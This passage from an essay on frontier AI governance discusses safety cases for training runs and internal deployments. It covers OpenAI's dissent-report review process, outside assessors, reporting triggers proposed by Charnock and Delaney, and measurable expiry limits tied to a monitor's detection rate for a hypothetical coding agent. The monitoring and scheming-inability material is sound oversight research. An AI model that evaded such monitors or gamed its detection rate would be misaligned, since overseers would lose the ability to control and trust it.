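OpenAI has proposed a deadline that comes before any deployment. In its September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The evidence could then affect whether the model acquires a dangerous ability or habit.

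The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn describes how the safety case would be reviewed. A colleague would first look for flaws in it, independently estimate the risk and write a "dissent report", and the training team would have to respond. The case would then go to the managers who hold a veto: a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, would be able to read it, and auditors would get enough access to verify it. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, the company would activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

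The public would get much less. After each investigation into a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its conclusions and the improvements it had made. It would also notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. Wallstreetcn lists no plan to publish the safety cases, so on this account the public would learn about a training run mainly if something went badly wrong.

The dissent report partly addresses Greenblatt's complaint that people who write safety cases become advocates, because it requires someone to argue the opposite side. But the dissenter would be an employee, and at least two of the senior reviewers run the research that a veto would stop. According to IT之家, OpenAI tries to counter this by holding the leaders of a run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. An external reviewer would probably learn more from the dissent report and the team's reply than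 from the safety case alone.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and said that its new requirements were slowing releases. It presented the work of its four outside assessors as a complement to those cases. But a run under way when Apollo signed up could finish long before Apollo reports on its four months at OpenAI. According to thezvi, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

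Outsiders who read evidence late need some assurance that nobody has changed it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in storage that prevents later edits. This would make an investigation after a training run more trustworthy, though it couldn't affect the decision to start the run.

### Reports when something changes

Internal models change too often for a single disclosure date to work. Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a developer significantly changes its use of internal models, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They think a fixed schedule is easier to enforce, while reports that follow a change are more informative. But such changes may be frequent, which could bring back the rushed or careless reports that Greenblatt wants to avoid.

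Delaney and colleagues define the trigger more precisely. Their rule covers any internal system that poses a higher risk than everything the developer has released, so a developer can't avoid it by keeping a model internal. If a change invalidates much of the earlier safety case, the developer has 14 days to send the regulator a comprehensive update. If the change affects only part of the case, the developer has the same 14 days to send a shorter update on that part. A significant, unforeseen incident also requires a new safety case. Otherwise the developer reports every three months and can largely repeat what it said before.

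Suppose the coding agent falls under this rule and the company lets it change critical code on 3 March. The agent is no more capable, but it has more opportunity to do harm, so an update is due by 17 March. If engineers give it access to their calendars on 20 March, that can probably wait for the quarterly report. Charnock and colleagues would also want to know if the company began using the agent to produce training data for another model, even if the company thought the old safety case covered the risk.

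In both proposals the developer decides whether a change is big enough to report. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends measurable limits, tied to the model's version, setting and capabilities, beyond which a safety case no longer holds. The coding agent's safety case might expire if the agent completed more than five of the 40 proxy tasks, or if the monitoring tool's detection rate fell below 85 percent. An auditor could check such limits far more easily than a company's opinion that nothing significant had changed.

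OpenAI's leaders have proposed similar limits for the whole industry. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. The check would therefore come before the new risk, whereas an update under Delaney and colleagues' rule can come up to two weeks after it. But OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify the figures it has published. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the levels.

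These triggers work only if the developer keeps measuring. If the coding agent's developer never stages another attack, it won't find out that the detection rate has dropped to 80 percent. Delaney and colleagues let companies reuse recent tests that are expensive to run and still valid, which is reasonable for a long study with human participants. But for a monitoring tool that faces a changing agent, a regulator would do better to require a newly measured detection rate in every quarterly report.
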